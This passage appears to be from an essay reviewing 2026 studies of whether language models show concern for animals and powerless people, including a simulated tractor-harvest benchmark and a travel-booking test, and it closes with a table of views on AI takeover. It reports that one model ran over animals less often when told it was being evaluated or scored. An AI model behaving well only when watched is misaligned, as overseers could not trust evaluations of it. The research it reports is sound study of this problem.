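Animals can be used to test whether today's models show concern for beings who cannot reciprocate. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) had nine language models drive tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it with no penalty or go around it, which usually took 2 units of fuel. Each tractor had enough fuel to bring in the whole harvest without hitting anything. All the models avoided rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they understood the choice.

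In one version, the instructions included a statement that the model's score would depend partly on its morality, without defining the word or mentioning animals. Another version omitted this statement. The table shows how often eight of the models drove over an animal they met. The first six models listed could reason at length before answering.

| Model | With the morality instruction | Without it |
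|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

About a fifth of the detours used no extra fuel, so models that drove over every animal did so even when they could have spared it without using more fuel. This is a problem for the hope that AI systems will be slightly kind by default, since even slight kindness would favour such a detour. But the animals were not real, and many models called the task a game or simulation. A person who runs over a pig in a video game may still be kind to real pigs, so the models' choices may not show how they would treat real animals.

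Adding just four points about how to operate the tractor weakened the morality instruction, raising the rate from about 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from about 4% to 39% for Gemini. All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that models spared some farm animals because the animals were worth money to the farmer, which would mean they were protected for the farmer's sake.

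Sonnet 5's rate fell from 19% to 10% when it was told that it was in an evaluation, and to below 1% when it was told that its treatment of animals counted towards its score. A model that behaves this way might treat people well only while someone who cares about them is scoring it.

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) reports a second test, in which ten models were asked to book outings for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. A model choosing at random would have picked an outing free of animal exploitation 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models did so less often, down to 19% for GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2.

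The researchers designed each request so that an outing that exploited animals was the best match, so a model that booked a bullfight for someone who wanted an authentic spectacle in Seville may have been following the customer's wishes. When the system prompt described a travel company that cared about animals, the models avoided exploitation 17 to 77 percentage points more often. Four models took both tests and ranked differently in each. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best at booking outings and worst at driving the tractor, so a good result in one test is a poor guide to how a model will behave in another.

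### Whether concern needs its own training

A model trained to cooperate only with partners who can repay it might learn nothing about how to treat those who can't. If so, developers who want AI systems to protect powerless people would have to train that concern separately. No study discussed here tests this directly, but some examine related questions.

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, asked three small open models to rate how much of a mind different beings and objects have, on a scale from 0 to 10. The models gave animals an average of 4.0, while 500 Americans gave them an average of 6.3. The researchers attribute the gap to safety training, which teaches models not to claim consciousness and also seems to make them see less of a mind in animals. When the researchers counteracted this effect, the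 ratings rose least for animals and more for chatbots, machines and natural objects.

Ratings for animals started higher than the other ratings, so they had less room to rise. Kim and colleagues also measured only whether models attribute minds to animals, and a model could believe that a pig has a mind without caring what happens to it. Their result shows that training on one subject can change a model's views on another, but it doesn't show that concern for animals requires separate training.

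Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to train the concern itself. After training on 3,000 specially written documents about compassion for animals, a model scored 77% on a 26-question test. Models trained in the more usual way, on example instructions and answers, scored 40%. The effect extended to compassion for humans, which is encouraging because it suggests that training on one group of non-reciprocators can help another. But the advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) likewise reports that compassion added in this way weakens under later training, by an amount that depends on the subject.

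Several of these studies come from Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a group that promotes this kind of training, so independent replications would be valuable. Researchers could also run a more direct test by training one copy of a model on dealings between partners who can repay each other, and another on the same number of examples that include people who never can. They could then compare how the two copies treat a powerless person who was absent from both training sets.

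### What each view predicts

The views differ about what would happen if people lost their economic value, and some of their predictions are testable before then.

| View | If people have nothing to offer | What to look for sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Trade protects people (Salib and Goldstein) | The protection ends | AI systems with enforceable contracts keep the peace better than those without |
| Institutions serve those they need (Kulveit and colleagues) | Institutions neglect people, even if no AI system is hostile | Governments become less responsive as they rely less on taxing wages |
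| Slight kindness is common (Christiano) | People get a small share if they pose no threat | Models take free or very cheap chances to help the powerless without prompting |
| Kindness takes many forms (Soares) | People die, or survive in a form they would not have chosen | Models that seem kind in ordinary cases help in ways people reject when they have more options |
| Developers can train lasting concern (Hinton) | AI systems look after people, perhaps too protectively | Trained concern survives new instructions and later training |

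More than one of these predictions could come true. A company might train a model with lasting concern for people, then lose its customers to a company whose model spends nothing on people. Each model could also be kind to the people it dealt with while the economy left them unable to afford land or energy. Protecting people would then require rules that bind the companies and governments using AI systems, and people would need to establish those rules while they could still enforce them.
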